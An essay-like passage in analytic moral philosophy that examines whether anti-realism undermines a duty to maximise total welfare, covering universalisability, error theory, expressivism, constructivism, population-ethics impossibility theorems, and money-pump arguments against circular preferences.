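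Egoism does this, because the principle that everyone ought to do whatever is best for themselves refers to nobody in particular, and the driver can follow it however many bicycles there are. Hare would reply that to accept it sincerely, the driver must want the cyclists to do what is best for them, even if they let down his tyres. But the driver can accept universalisability and reject Hare's account of prescription, on which "ought" always expresses what the speaker wants. A chess player can judge that her opponent ought to take her queen while hoping that he won't. Nagel thinks we can arrive at universal principles by asking what any person would have reason to do in a given situation, and that it is a substantive moral question whether the answer lets people favour themselves.

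### What refusing to universalise costs

If my moral judgements are only about me, I lose my grounds for criticising other people. Suppose B says that he ought to have A imprisoned but that C ought not to have B imprisoned, and admits that the cases are otherwise the same. Someone who has given up universalisability can dislike what B is doing, but can't object that B must identify a relevant difference between the cases. Similarly, a person who judges only that she must not sacrifice ten billion humans for the sake of small minds has no moral objection to somebody else doing so. She could still try to stop him because she cares about the humans, but she couldn't tell him that he was making a mistake. Most people who find the utilitarian conclusion monstrous want to say at least that he is mistaken.

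She also finds it harder to criticise herself. If a difference in person alone can justify a different judgement, it is unclear why a difference in date alone can't. She could then condemn what she did last year and do it again tomorrow without explaining what had changed. Winch avoids most of this problem because he makes an exception only for an agent's own decisions in certain serious dilemmas. He could still condemn a captain who hanged Billy out of spite. But such a limited exception will not help someone who wants to reject the duty to maximise welfare in general.

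People who accept universal but agent-relative principles can criticise others freely. A mother who thinks that all parents should put their own children first can blame a father who neglects his. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that such principles have a different fault. A theory is directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are worse achieved than if nobody had followed it. Suppose Ann and Bob can each give a benefit of 1 to their own child or 2 to the other's child. If both put their own child first, each child gets 1, but if neither does, each child gets 2.

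| | Bob helps his own child | Bob helps Ann's child |
|---|---|---|
| Ann helps her own child | Ann's child gets 1, Bob's gets 1 | Ann's child gets 3, Bob's gets 0 |
| Ann helps Bob's child | Ann's child gets 0, Bob's gets 3 | Ann's child gets 2, Bob's gets 2 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann's child gets 1 more if she helps her own child, and the same is true for Bob. If both parents help their own child, each child gets 1. If they both help the other's child instead, each child gets 2. Parents who both help their own child have successfully done what the principle requires, but they have both failed by its standards. This can't happen to utilitarians, because they all have the same aim. If they all successfully do what would best achieve it, they won't achieve it less well than they would have otherwise.

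Egoism is collectively self-defeating for the same reason, for example when Ann and Bob each try to benefit themselves. Parfit thought this was not an objection to egoism as a theory of what is rational for an individual, because such a theory need not work as a code for a group, but he thought a morality should. So someone who presents egoism as a moral principle for everyone can't use this defence.

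Ann and Bob could promise to help each other's children, and their own aims give them a reason to do so. Such promises work well between two parents who know each other, but much less well among thousands of strangers who can't check on one another. Parfit therefore proposed revising partial moralities so that parents should all help one another's children when their own children would do better if they all did so. Someone who has given up universalisability is worse placed to accept this revision. If Ann has given it up, her judgements apply only to herself, so she can resolve to help Bob's child but can't say that they both ought to cooperate.

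The revised morality still differs greatly from utilitarianism. Suppose Ann has the same choice as before but Bob is unable to help anyone. If she helps his child, it gains 2 and hers gets nothing, so the parents' aims conflict and no arrangement would serve both better. The total view requires her to help Bob's child, but she can help her own without defeating any aim she and Bob could achieve together. Humans who gave up everything to benefit a vast population of small minds would be in her position, because the small minds could do nothing for them in return.

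## What each form of anti-realism rules out

A moral anti-realist can object to every view about what people ought to do, including partial moralities and Hare's utilitarianism, by denying that any such view is true in a substantial sense. How much this rules out depends on the form of anti-realism. Error theorists think that moral judgements try to state facts and always fail. Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes or plans instead of describing anything. Subjectivists and constructivists, who count as anti-realists only on narrower definitions of realism, accept that there are moral truths but think that people's attitudes make them true.

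### Error theory

Mackie argued in 1977 that ordinary moral judgements imply an authority that nothing in the world has. Richard Joyce developed a similar argument in 2001. *Ethics without errors* (Dines 2023) divides Joyce's argument into a step about concepts and a step about the world. Joyce's model is the Polynesian concept of tapu. A thing is tapu if it is unclean in a way that spreads by contact and that rituals such as washing can remove. Nothing is unclean in that way, so nothing is tapu. Joyce thinks an obligation, similarly, has to give people a reason to act regardless of what they want. He argues there are no such reasons, so nobody has any obligations.

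If Joyce is right, it is false that an agent ought to maximise total welfare, but also false that the rescuers ought to free Jones from the transmitter room or that we ought not to replace ten billion humans with small minds. Someone who adopts error theory to protect the humans therefore gives up every moral objection to sacrificing them. She can't claim a moral right to refuse either, if a right is more than the absence of a duty, because that would be another moral claim. She still has her preferences, but they could just as easily favour maximising total welfare as oppose it.

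Error theories can be narrower than this. Dines mentions a utilitarian who thinks only claims about moral rights are mistaken. That theory would strengthen the case for maximising by removing one of the main objections to it. An error theory about obligation alone would remove the duty to maximise but could still allow some outcomes to be better than others.

Error theorists also have to decide what to do with moral language. Abolitionists would stop using it, while substitutionists would replace it with error-free language. Dines doubts that either policy fits people's reasons for becoming error theorists, and argues that universal error theory is false because we can't do without an ethical point of view. Even if he is wrong, people who stopped believing in obligations could agree to live by a rule of maximising total welfare or by a rule against it, and error theory would not help them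 choose.

### Expressivism and generalised benevolence

For an expressivist, "there is no duty to maximise total welfare" is itself a moral judgement. It expresses an attitude, perhaps tolerance of people who do not maximise. Accepting a theory about the nature of moral judgements doesn't commit anyone to that attitude, so an expressivist can accept or reject the duty. Expressivists can even call the duty real. In his quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn tries to explain how they can talk about moral truth while meaning no more by it than their attitudes allow.

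The philosopher J. J. C. Smart was both a utilitarian and a non-cognitivist (the broader term for this kind of view). In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he says he cannot prove utilitarianism, because ultimate principles depend on people's attitudes. He appeals instead to generalised benevolence, a disposition to seek happiness for all humans, or all sentient beings, counting oneself equally with the others. He thinks this sentiment exists in any group with whom it is worth discussing ethics.

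Smart also uses non-cognitivism against utilitarianism's rivals. Suppose I promised a dying man on a desert island that I would give his gold to a jockey club. Nobody else knows about the promise, and a hospital needs the gold for an X-ray machine. A realist such as W. D. Ross can say that the duty to keep promises is real whether we like it or not. A non-cognitivist who would keep the promise has to explain why she cares more about a secret promise than about people dying of tumours. Smart expects many people to side with the hospital once they see the choice this way. So giving up moral facts can make utilitarianism harder to resist, though Smart admits his argument has less force against principles of fairness.

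However, generalised benevolence is not the same as a desire for the greatest total. Smart imagines parents who can send one of four equally able sons to Eton and the others to an adequate grammar school, or send all four to a fairly good school. Suppose that, compared with the grammar school, Eton would add 10 units to one boy's happiness and the fairly good school would add 2 to each boy's. The totals are 10 and 8, but Smart thinks a parent who prefers the second option may be just as sympathetic and benevolent as one who prefers the first. He considers such disagreements rare, because it is seldom possible to make one person very much happier without increasing happiness in general. That may be true of schools, but disagreements about 10¹⁵ tiny benefits would be much larger.

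Smart's attitudes to creating new beings also differ from some other people's. He prefers a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, and he writes of anyone who feels otherwise, "I do not know how to argue with him." He also doesn't think everyone has to value simple pleasures as highly as complex ones. If a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, we should replace most humans with a larger number of sheep, and the same reasoning would extend to fish and beetles. Smart finds this hard to accept. He suspects that most of his readers have a basic preference for more intellectual pleasures, and he treats the dispute with those who lack it as an ultimate difference in attitude.

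A person's benevolence can also extend only to their own tribe, generation or species. Smart says he could accuse such a person of limited vision but not of confusion. He applies this to beings superior to us, including ultra-intelligent conscious machines, whose happiness might not matter to a utilitarian who values only human happiness. An expressivist with this attitude can refuse to give up resources to super-beneficiaries without making a mistake about moral facts or logic.

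Allan Gibbard, another expressivist, tried to show that we have more reason to be utilitarians than Smart's appeal to sentiment suggests. In the lectures published as *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard 2007), he treated moral questions as questions about how to plan our lives together, including when to feel guilt and resentment. Lenman's review of *Reconciling Our Aims*, the book that grew out of the lectures, sets out his argument:

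1. Morality should let us live together on a basis that nobody could reasonably reject.
2. It is unreasonable to reject an arrangement that one would have agreed to under fair conditions.
3. Conditions are fair if nobody knows who they will be and everyone has an equal chance of being anyone.
4. Under those conditions, a rational person would choose the rules with the highest average utility.

The first premise comes from Scanlon and the last step from Harsanyi. With a fixed population, the highest average is also the highest total.

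Lenman largely agrees with Gibbard about what moral judgements are but rejects the third premise. Suppose one option gives you ten units of fun and me none, while another gives us four each. A person who has an equal chance of being either of us and wants as much fun as possible will choose the first, because it gives an average of five units rather than four. Lenman takes this as a sign that the veil is a poor model of fairness. Expressivism does not settle whether he is right, because it holds that judgements about fairness, like other moral judgements, do not report moral facts.

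Gibbard also argues that people with separate aims can each end up with less of what they want, as Parfit's parents do, and that everyone should therefore share a single set of aims. Lenman replies with the example of two rivals, Troilus and Diomedes, who are both courting Cressida. A demon could give each man a one-in-four chance of success if both pursue her and a one-in-three chance if both hold back. Lenman doubts that the mere possibility of such a demon obliges the men to stop competing and care equally about each other's success. This seems right, because they have a reason to make a deal if they ever meet the demon but can keep their separate aims until then.

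### Subjectivism and constructivism

On a simple form of subjectivism, "I ought to maximise total welfare" is true if I approve of maximising it. Smart thought the difference between subjectivism and expressivism didn't matter for his purposes, because both make ultimate principles depend on attitudes. But for a subjectivist, it is a fact that people who approve of maximising total welfare have this duty and that others don't.

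Constructivists allow people to be wrong about their duties. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street 2010), Sharon Street starts from the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values some things. On her view, a claim about what a person has reason to do is true if it follows from that standpoint, given the non-moral facts. Suppose Clara cares equally about everyone in a fixed population, has preferences that satisfy Harsanyi's premises, and values doing whatever is best on balance. A duty to maximise total welfare follows from her values, so she is mistaken if she denies having it, however sincerely. Someone who cares most about her own family has no such duty, even if a utilitarian has persuaded her that she does.

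Street accepts that reasons could vary much more widely than this. She discusses ideally coherent eccentrics, imaginary people whose values are bizarre but consistent and fully informed. One, invented by Parfit, is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains except those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought him irrational, but Street defends him. Gibbard's more disturbing example is a coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. On Street's view, he would have most reason to torture them, and everybody else would have reason to stop him.

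A coherent maximiser is just as possible. If she valued nothing but total welfare, she would have most reason to replace humanity with enough small minds, and humans would have every reason to resist. They could not show her that she was wrong, nor could she show that a person who gave no weight to small minds was wrong. Such a person may even be more stable than the man who is indifferent to his suffering on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's point that if this man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves will be in conflict. A person who ignores small minds avoids that conflict because they will never become a small mind.

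It is not entirely clear whose standpoint matters. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) argue that a claim Street regards as true, that Ann has reason to buy a calculator, follows neither from Ann's own practical standpoint nor from that of agents in general. The choice of standpoint affects who has the duty. If the agent's standpoint matters, the coherent maximiser ought to maximise, but if the standpoint of the person judging her matters, a parent can truly say that she ought not to.

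Kantian constructivists try to avoid this variation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* entry, they derive obligations from the nature of rational agency, so the obligations bind every rational being whatever it desires. A duty to maximise would therefore bind either all rational beings or none. If rational agency required us to add up everyone's welfare, no one could escape the duty by appealing to their own values. Nor could Smart appeal to his values if rational agency instead forbade us to sacrifice one person for the sake of many.

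### Ethics without a ranking of populations

Some anti-realists have a more detailed proposal for population ethics, which starts from individuals' interests and goals and denies that one population is ever objectively better than another. It draws on Johann Frick, who compares creating people to making promises. We ought to keep the promises we make, but that gives us no reason to make more promises just to keep them. Similarly, a person's welfare matters if that person exists, but that gives us no reason to create people in order to have more welfare. The proposal also draws on David Heyd's *Genethics*. Heyd discusses God's judgement that everything he had made was very good, and asks whether it was good for God, good for the people he had made, or simply good. The proposal rules out the last answer, because it denies that anything is simply good.

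This leaves a minimal morality and a choice of ideals. Minimal morality requires us to respect other people's interests and goals, even if they can't do anything for us, and to help when it is easy. Anyone who wants to do more has to decide what the most altruistic life would be. People who want to be as fit as possible face a similar choice, since a sprinter and a marathon runner are both fit but train differently. One altruist may focus on existing people, another may want to create as many happy people as possible, and a third may care most about not creating anyone who would regret being born. None of the three is mistaken, and minimal morality still applies to all of them.

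This proposal divides the repugnant conclusion into two cases. If a flourishing population already exists, nobody may replace it with a larger and less happy one against its members' wishes, because that would violate minimal morality. If settlers are deciding how to fill an empty galaxy, they may choose a few excellent lives or a great many slightly good ones, depending on their ideals. The proposal rules out both a duty to create small minds and sacrificing existing humans to make room for them.

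Its defenders concede more when it is settled who exists and what they want. They accept that the altruistic ideal will then largely agree in practice with preference utilitarianism. Suppose the choice is again between helping ten billion humans and helping 10¹⁵ small minds that already exist. If the strength of everyone's preferences matches the size of the benefits, an altruist of this kind will help the small minds. The defenders could have conceded less, because Smart's example of the parents shows that one can be equally benevolent towards everybody without favouring the largest sum. An altruist might instead compare claims one by one.

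Even an altruist who adds up preferences has only adopted an ideal, which other people are free to reject. Minimal morality might still bring back part of the duty, since it requires us to help when helping is easy. Helping one small mind may take almost no effort, but helping 10¹⁵ of them could take everything we have. Whether the small requests add up to a large demand depends on the scope of minimal morality, which its defenders leave vague. They also admit they have no fully satisfying answer to the non-identity problem. Their best suggestion for why we should create Ian at 10 instead of Kim at 1 is that choosing Kim shows too little concern for newly created people as a group.

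A more serious difficulty is explaining why someone who cares only about total welfare should let minimal morality limit what she does. Defenders of minimal morality can say that it protects everyone's goals, including hers, and that people with different ideals do well to cooperate. This may persuade her while she needs other people's cooperation. If she becomes powerful enough to do without it, they can't reply that minimal morality is objectively true, because they are anti-realists. Humans would then be safe from her only if she happened to put respect for their goals above her ideal.

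### From impossibility results to error theory

Population ethics may also provide an argument for anti-realism. The three premises that lead to the repugnant conclusion are a problem mainly for people who reject that conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved stronger results, and Cowie (2022), in *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory*, uses one of them to argue that there are no moral truths. It shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five of these conditions, which are stated here roughly:

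1. Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, everyone within each is equally well off, and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, then that one is better.
2. Weak non-sadism: for some number of lives at some negative level, adding them is never better than adding any number of lives worth living.
3. Non-extreme priority: a slight gain to one person does not outweigh a very large loss to each of enough other people.
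4. Weak quality addition: adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.
5. Non-elitism: a slight loss to one person is no worse overall if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level.

Cowie argues that no moral claims are true unless these five conditions are all true, which they can't be because they are inconsistent. To explain why one false condition would affect the rest of morality, he suggests that all five are part of the concept of goodness. He relies on Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau, who hold that some moral claims, such as that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure, are true in virtue of our concepts. If the concept of goodness requires five things that can't all hold, nothing is good, just as nothing is a round square. It wouldn't be enough that each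 condition seems as certain as 1 + 1 = 2, because discovering an error there might show only that we have no moral knowledge.

Concepts alone cannot establish that anything is good, any more than the concept of God can establish that God exists. Cowie therefore restates each condition as a claim about what would be true if anything were good. The argument still works, because if anything's being good would imply a contradiction, nothing is good. He grants that he hasn't proved that the conditions are conceptual truths. But the argument has the advantage of requiring no view about what reality ultimately contains, which error theorists and realists usually can't settle.

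In *Impossible Ethics*, Moberger (2024) replies that the conditions are not certain enough. The total view violates weak quality addition because it ranks adding a million people at welfare level −100 and 30 billion at 0.01 above adding a million people at 100. The first option adds 200 million units of welfare and the second adds 100 million. Many people find this ranking appalling, but it would be an exaggeration to say that total utilitarians do not understand the word "good". The average view violates weak non-sadism, and its supporters seem to understand the word too.

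Moberger also objects that if inconsistency among compelling claims showed that our concepts were defective, much of philosophy would be in the same position as ethics. The problem of free will, for example, consists of claims that each seem compelling but can't all be true: that free will is incompatible with determinism, that it is incompatible with indeterminism, and that people are morally responsible, which requires free will. Anyone who accepts Cowie's conclusion also has to believe that torture for fun is not wrong at all, and it is hard to see why we should accept that rather than reject a disputed theory about concepts.

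Moberger has the stronger argument here. The theorem shows that some plausible principle about populations is false, and a total utilitarian can say which one. So the result helps those who want to defend the duty to maximise at least as much as those who want to avoid it.

A similar argument for non-cognitivism is no stronger. Shelly Kagan suggested to Larry Temkin that if morality is only a tool, "it might be that the best such tool is an inconsistent model". Arrhenius has also suggested that non-cognitivists could worry less about his theorems. Moberger replies that a theory isn't supported by the comfort it would bring.

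Some readers may think that Cowie's argument undermines only claims about which outcomes are better. He is willing to settle for this weaker conclusion for now, and it would be more useful for avoiding the duty to maximise. If no outcome is better than another, there can't be a duty to bring about the best one, but duties that don't depend on a ranking of outcomes might survive, including Scanlon's duty to rescue Jones. This is the only form of error theory considered here that removes the duty to maximise without also removing its main rivals. But Cowie doubts that only claims about outcomes would be undermined, because almost every moral theory gives some role to good outcomes, and philosophers have constructed similar paradoxes about which acts are wrong.

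### What would bring the duty back

A universal error theory is the only form of anti-realism that rules out a duty to maximise total welfare. Even if it is true, people could still prefer to maximise total welfare or have a convention that requires it.

| View | What happens to the duty | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Universal error theory | It is false, like every rival duty | Nothing, though people may still want the greatest total |
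| Error theory about value only | There is no best outcome to bring about | A duty to add up claims directly, without ranking outcomes |
| Expressivism | Accepting or rejecting it remains open | An attitude of concern for the greatest total |
| Subjectivism and Street's constructivism | It binds some agents and not others | Values from which it follows |
| Kantian constructivism | It binds every rational agent or none | An argument that rational agency requires adding up welfare |
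| Minimal morality with optional ideals | It becomes an ideal that people may reject | A requirement to adopt the ideal and put it before minimal morality |

For expressivists, subjectivists and followers of Street, the missing premise is a set of attitudes that match the five claims behind the conclusion. A person has to care only about welfare, add it up, weigh everyone's equally, include every being that exists or might exist, and be resolved to produce as much as possible. Few people have all of these attitudes. The parent in Smart's example who prefers the fairly good school does not simply add up welfare, and someone who is benevolent only towards her own species does not include every being. Each can reject the duty without believing in a moral fact that forbids it, but only while their attitudes stay the same.

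## Whether consistency binds someone who believes in no moral facts

People's attitudes can conflict. Someone may like every step of an argument about populations but hate its conclusion. A realist would have to conclude that at least one step is false, but an anti-realist might wonder whether she has to do anything at all. In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers abandoning the argument.

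Alexander responds to MacAskill's version of the argument for the repugnant conclusion, which starts with five billion people at happiness level 100 and reaches a vast population at 0.01 by alternately adding happy people and sharing happiness equally. He compares a philosopher who presents this argument to a mugger. If every set of axioms has terrible implications, he writes, "I will just refuse to extend things to infinity". If a friendly AI offered him 28 changes to the world, each obviously better than the one before, and the last left him with seagulls pecking out his eyes, he would turn down the first change, even though this would feel like giving up some welfare.

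He is less defiant in his follow-up on Astral Codex Ten. He says he was doing philosophy like everyone else, because he was weighing a strong intuition that the conclusion is wrong against weaker intuitions that the steps are right. He describes himself as "kind of a moral nonrealist who is playing at moral realism", since this helps make his intuitions more coherent. He also accepts that facts can force him to change his mind. If he thinks suffering is wrong and learns that animals suffer, he can't ignore their suffering. But he would rather leave this part of population ethics vague until someone finds rules that fit his intuitions better.

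This position is harder to hold than it sounds. Alexander proposes that creating happy people is morally neutral, and he defends the equalising step against a reader who compared it to communism. But if creating happy people is neutral, it is hard to object to Huemer's version of the first step, which also makes everyone who already exists better off. Alexander would then accept both steps and reject only their result.

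### Why a realist can prefer simple theories

Zhao uses the term "radical moral theorizing" for the search for a consistent, simple and explanatorily deep theory, even one that overrides many ordinary judgements. Utilitarianism is the obvious example, since it has a single principle. Zhao argues that only realists can appeal to the most natural reason for wanting such a theory.

The reason is a form of scientific inference that Zhao applies to morality. If two students hand in identical essays, their teacher will infer that they worked together, because identical essays would be likely if they had and nearly impossible if they hadn't. Now suppose it is wrong to injure people, to break promises and to leave kindness unreturned. A pluralist explains this with many separate duties. If there are n possible duties, and each may or may not hold, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of moral facts, only one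 of which matches the actual facts. A unitary theory explains it with one feature, such as causing suffering, that makes all these acts wrong. If m features could play this role, there are only m possible sets, and again one matches.

Let n be 10 and m be 20, and suppose that all the possibilities within each theory are equally likely. The actual facts then have a probability of 1/1,024 under pluralism and 1/20 under the unitary theory, which makes them about 51 times as likely under the unitary theory. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each hypothesis by how probable it makes the evidence. Someone who at first thought pluralism ten times as likely as the unitary theory should therefore end up thinking the unitary theory about five times as likely as pluralism.

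Suppose each of our ten judgements has a 90 per cent chance of being right. Each conflict between the unitary theory and a judgement then divides the theory's odds by nine. With one conflict, the evidence still favours the theory by about 2 to 1, but with two it favours pluralism by more than 4 to 1. If our judgements were only 70 per cent reliable, each conflict would divide the theory's odds by a little over two. Zhao thinks this helps to explain why realists disagree about theory. W. D. Ross thought our basic duties as self-evident as mathematical axioms, so he left ordinary morality largely unchanged. Huemer thinks that many intuitions come from bias or from the way a case is described, and he is willing to give up a lot of them.

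A pluralist, who believes in many separate duties, can object that the possibilities are not equally likely. She need not think that injuring people is as likely to be permissible as wrong. If she gives each of the ten duties a 90 per cent chance of holding, the probability of the actual facts under pluralism is 35 per cent, much more than 1/20. Zhao could reply that this counts the evidence twice, since the pluralist expects injury to be wrong only because she already judges that it is.

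Zhao counts as a realist anyone who believes in moral truths in a substantial sense, including truths that depend on people's minds, so a constructivist like Street could use the argument too. But the argument may not help her much. If what she ought to do depends on what she values, and she values many unrelated things, she should expect the truth about her duties to be complicated. Zhao doubts that expressivists can use the argument, because it requires degrees of moral belief that obey the laws of probability.

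### Other reasons for wanting a simple theory

An anti-realist might want a simple theory because it is easier to use. Zhao replies that people make most everyday moral judgements without effort, whereas a utilitarian has to estimate the consequences of many possible acts. Convenience also seems a strange reason for believing that one may kill one person to save five. Even if convenience counts for something, it is unclear how much. A realist can weigh simplicity against agreement with our judgements by asking how much each raises the probability that a theory is true. An anti-realist has no such common measure, so simplicity might only break ties.

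Another reason is moral. Shelly Kagan objects to "dangling distinctions", which we treat as morally important although nothing deeper explains why they matter. A distinction based on skin colour might fit a slaveholder's intuitions perfectly, but that doesn't justify it. Kagan thinks the distinction between doing harm and allowing it has the same fault, and someone who gives it up is much closer to a theory like utilitarianism. Zhao considers reading this as an appeal to fairness: if I blame Tom for breaking a promise, I must blame Jane for doing the same unless there is a relevant difference between them. But most people don't think they need a deeper explanation of why drowning someone is worse than failing to rescue them. They are probably surer that it is worse than they are of any general ban on unexplained distinctions. Explanations also have to stop somewhere, and Kagan doesn't explain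 why his own distinction between doing the most good and doing less matters.

The remaining reason for an anti-realist to want consistency is personal taste. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett said that, as a non-realist, he wanted general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected" as a person. Zhao thinks morality is too serious for taste to settle, especially since it involves blaming other people. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park, it would be wrong for one member to insist on a film. Similarly, someone who became a utilitarian because she likes simple theories should not condemn people who refuse to kill one person to save five. This reply depends on most people not sharing her taste. It also gives her little reason to reject the theory in choices that affect only herself.

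Zhao concludes that anti-realists can resolve particular inconsistencies, but may have no justification for giving up large parts of ordinary morality to get a better theory. If so, anti-realism weakens the case for utilitarianism to the extent that the case relies on simplicity. It weakens Huemer's argument for the repugnant conclusion less, because people find each of his premises attractive whether or not they care about simplicity. It also gives someone like Smart, who was a utilitarian out of benevolence, no reason to change his view.

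### Contradictory and circular preferences

In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Carlsmith reports that some of his realist friends would stop caring about consistency and transitivity if they became anti-realists. Most of them are total utilitarians, but if they were free to choose, they would take utopia over any number of slightly happy lizards. Carlsmith agrees that an anti-realist never has to choose the lizards, but he thinks people who welcome this freedom often confuse contradictory preferences with circular ones.

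Nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it. Carlsmith thinks of ethics as deciding what to do, so for him a contradictory set of decisions is one that nobody can carry out, whatever they believe about moral facts. Some contradictions are less obvious. I can't give everyone equal consideration and also be especially helpful to my friends. Nor can I follow all three of these policies:

- Blame people who let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit.
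- Don't blame people who buy such a suit instead of paying to save a distant child.
- Blame both groups or neither.

I can follow any two of them. Someone who shrugs and says that she doesn't mind being inconsistent will still have to break one.

People can have contradictory attitudes. Zhao mentions that they tend to consider a policy safe when told it has a 90 per cent chance of success, and risky when told it has a 10 per cent chance of failure. Someone like this will still either adopt the policy or not. Her inconsistency doesn't get her everything she wants, and it lets whoever describes the policy influence what she does.

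Circular preferences are different, because a person can act on them. In Huemer's example, A+ slightly improves A's excellent lives and adds many barely good ones, and Z gives everyone in A+ the same low but positive welfare. Someone could choose A+ over A, Z over A+, and A over Z whenever she has just two options, and follow some further rule when she has all three. But she can't have these preferences and also avoid preferring things in a circle. In a second essay, Carlsmith imagines a person who expresses the three preferences on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and on Thursday says that it would be crazy to prefer things in a circle. Each answer pleases her audience, but nobody could be the agent that all four answers describe.

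### Paying to end up where one started

The usual objection to circular preferences is that they make a person vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose a planner who has not yet created anyone holds a contract for A. She prefers A+ to A, Z to A+, and A to Z, and would pay a dollar for each exchange she prefers. She pays to exchange A for A+, then A+ for Z, and then Z for A. She ends up with her original contract and three dollars less.

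Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends arguments of this kind and gives A, A+ and Z as one source of circular preferences. He admits that the planner can escape the simple version by stopping at A+, because she can foresee that if she gets Z she will pay to return to A. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works on people who think ahead, as long as the exploiter is persistent. However, the reasoning requires the planner to trust herself to choose rationally even after she has chosen irrationally.

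In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this assumption. In their version, the planner knows that she will receive up to three offers and that the series ends as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay a dollar to end the offers | A, less a dollar | Z, from the second offer | Accept |
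| Second: exchange A for Z | Z | A+, from the third offer | Accept |
| Third: exchange A for A+ | A+ | A | Accept |

She works backwards from the last offer. She would accept the third offer, because she prefers A+ to A. Refusing the second would therefore leave her with A+, and she prefers Z to A+, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would then leave her with Z, and she would rather pay a dollar to keep A. So she pays immediately, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three.

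Carlsmith imagines an anti-realist who answers that she will decide which option she would choose from all three, plan to get it, and stick to the plan. Alexander's refusal of the first change is a similar strategy. Gustafsson replies that by the time the planner receives the third offer, she has no reason to stick to her plan. Nobody can pump her any more, and she prefers A+ to A, so sticking to the plan would mean acting against her preference, which he thinks is irrational. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she has given up her cyclic preferences, as the argument was meant to show she should. She might instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson considers this irrational too.

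Carlsmith isn't persuaded. He cites Parfit's example of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she can tell that he will pay her when they arrive, even though he will gain nothing by paying once he is there. People who keep such commitments do better than people who don't. An anti-realist also has little reason to accept Gustafsson's limits on what people may care about, which he himself says go beyond a purely formal theory. If a man can coherently be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, as Street thinks, then the planner can coherently care about sticking to her plan.

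Plans are less useful when the offers come as a surprise. But the anti-realist in Carlsmith's dialogue estimates how much he would lose in practice and decides it is very little compared with having to accept the lizards. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can extend the series of offers so that the planner pays more than a million dollars, but nobody is likely to meet such an exploiter. Gustafsson would say this doesn't matter, because he thinks rational preferences would never make someone pay for what she could keep for free, even in a very unlikely situation. This reply makes the argument less persuasive to an anti-realist. Money pumps were supposed to appeal to her existing desire for money, and she may not care whether she is rational in Gustafsson's sense.

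Paying to end up back where you started can even seem reasonable. In a case that Carlsmith takes from Johann Frick, a woman would rather have a moderately happy child than no child. She would rather have no child than pay for an expensive operation that would make her child very happy, but if she had a child whom the operation could help, she would be obliged to pay for it. She pays to conceive, believing that no such operation exists. She then learns that it does and pays for it, thinking it is too late to avoid having the child. Finally, she learns that she isn't pregnant yet and pays to avoid becoming pregnant.

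One can remove this circle by treating "a child whom I fail to help" and "a child whom nobody can help" as different outcomes. Gustafsson allows such distinctions only if it is rational to care about the difference, so the argument again depends on a judgement about what people may care about.

### What coherence costs

Breaking the circle would save the planner a dollar, so defenders of money-pump arguments often present coherence as free money. Carlsmith replies that she would have to stop preferring A+ to A, Z to A+, or A to Z, and that she may care about each of these preferences much more than about a dollar. One could treat the preferences as three small agents inside her and use Harsanyi's theorem to argue that they would all do better if they agreed on how to trade off their goals. But her preference for A over Z may be only a disposition to choose A when Z is the alternative, with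 no utility function of its own.

Circular preferences cause more serious trouble once chance is involved. Carlsmith turns Huemer's argument about combinations into one about lotteries. Someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. An even chance of apples or pears then seems better than an even chance of oranges or grapes if she compares apples with oranges and pears with grapes, but worse if she compares apples with grapes and pears with oranges. If she always chooses the lottery with the better prizes, she has to choose each over the other, which is a contradiction.

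Carlsmith later added that he had misstated the principle behind this example. His version said that a lottery is better if, for every prize in the other lottery, it offers a better prize with at least the same probability. For someone who likes apples best, this would make an even chance of an apple or poison better than an even chance of an orange or a pear, because the apple is better than both. The example still works if we pair each prize in one lottery with its own equally likely prize in the other.

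We can adapt a pair of lotteries from Gustafsson to show that the planner faces the same problem. She rolls a die to decide which world to create.

| Die roll | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | A+, less a dollar |
| 3 or 4 | Z | A, less a dollar |
| 5 or 6 | A+ | Z, less a dollar |

Whatever she rolls, she prefers the result of the second lottery. But both lotteries give her the same one-in-three chance of each world, and the second costs her a dollar. So she has to deny either that a lottery is better if its result is better on every roll, or that having the same chances and less money is worse. Neither principle is a law of logic, and an anti-realist can reject one of them. But people routinely rely on both, for instance when they buy insurance or compare medical treatments. Having to give one up is a better reason to avoid circular preferences than the risk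 of losing a few dollars to an exploiter.

### Leaving some worlds unranked

The planner could break the circle by leaving some pairs of worlds unranked. This would violate completeness, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. AI safety researchers have often written that "coherence theorems" prove that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another in some way they care about and better in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no such theorems exist. The standard theorem links the axioms to expected utility, but it doesn't show that people who violate them will lose out. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they rely on assumptions that may be false. A follow-up post, *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, states the researchers' claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

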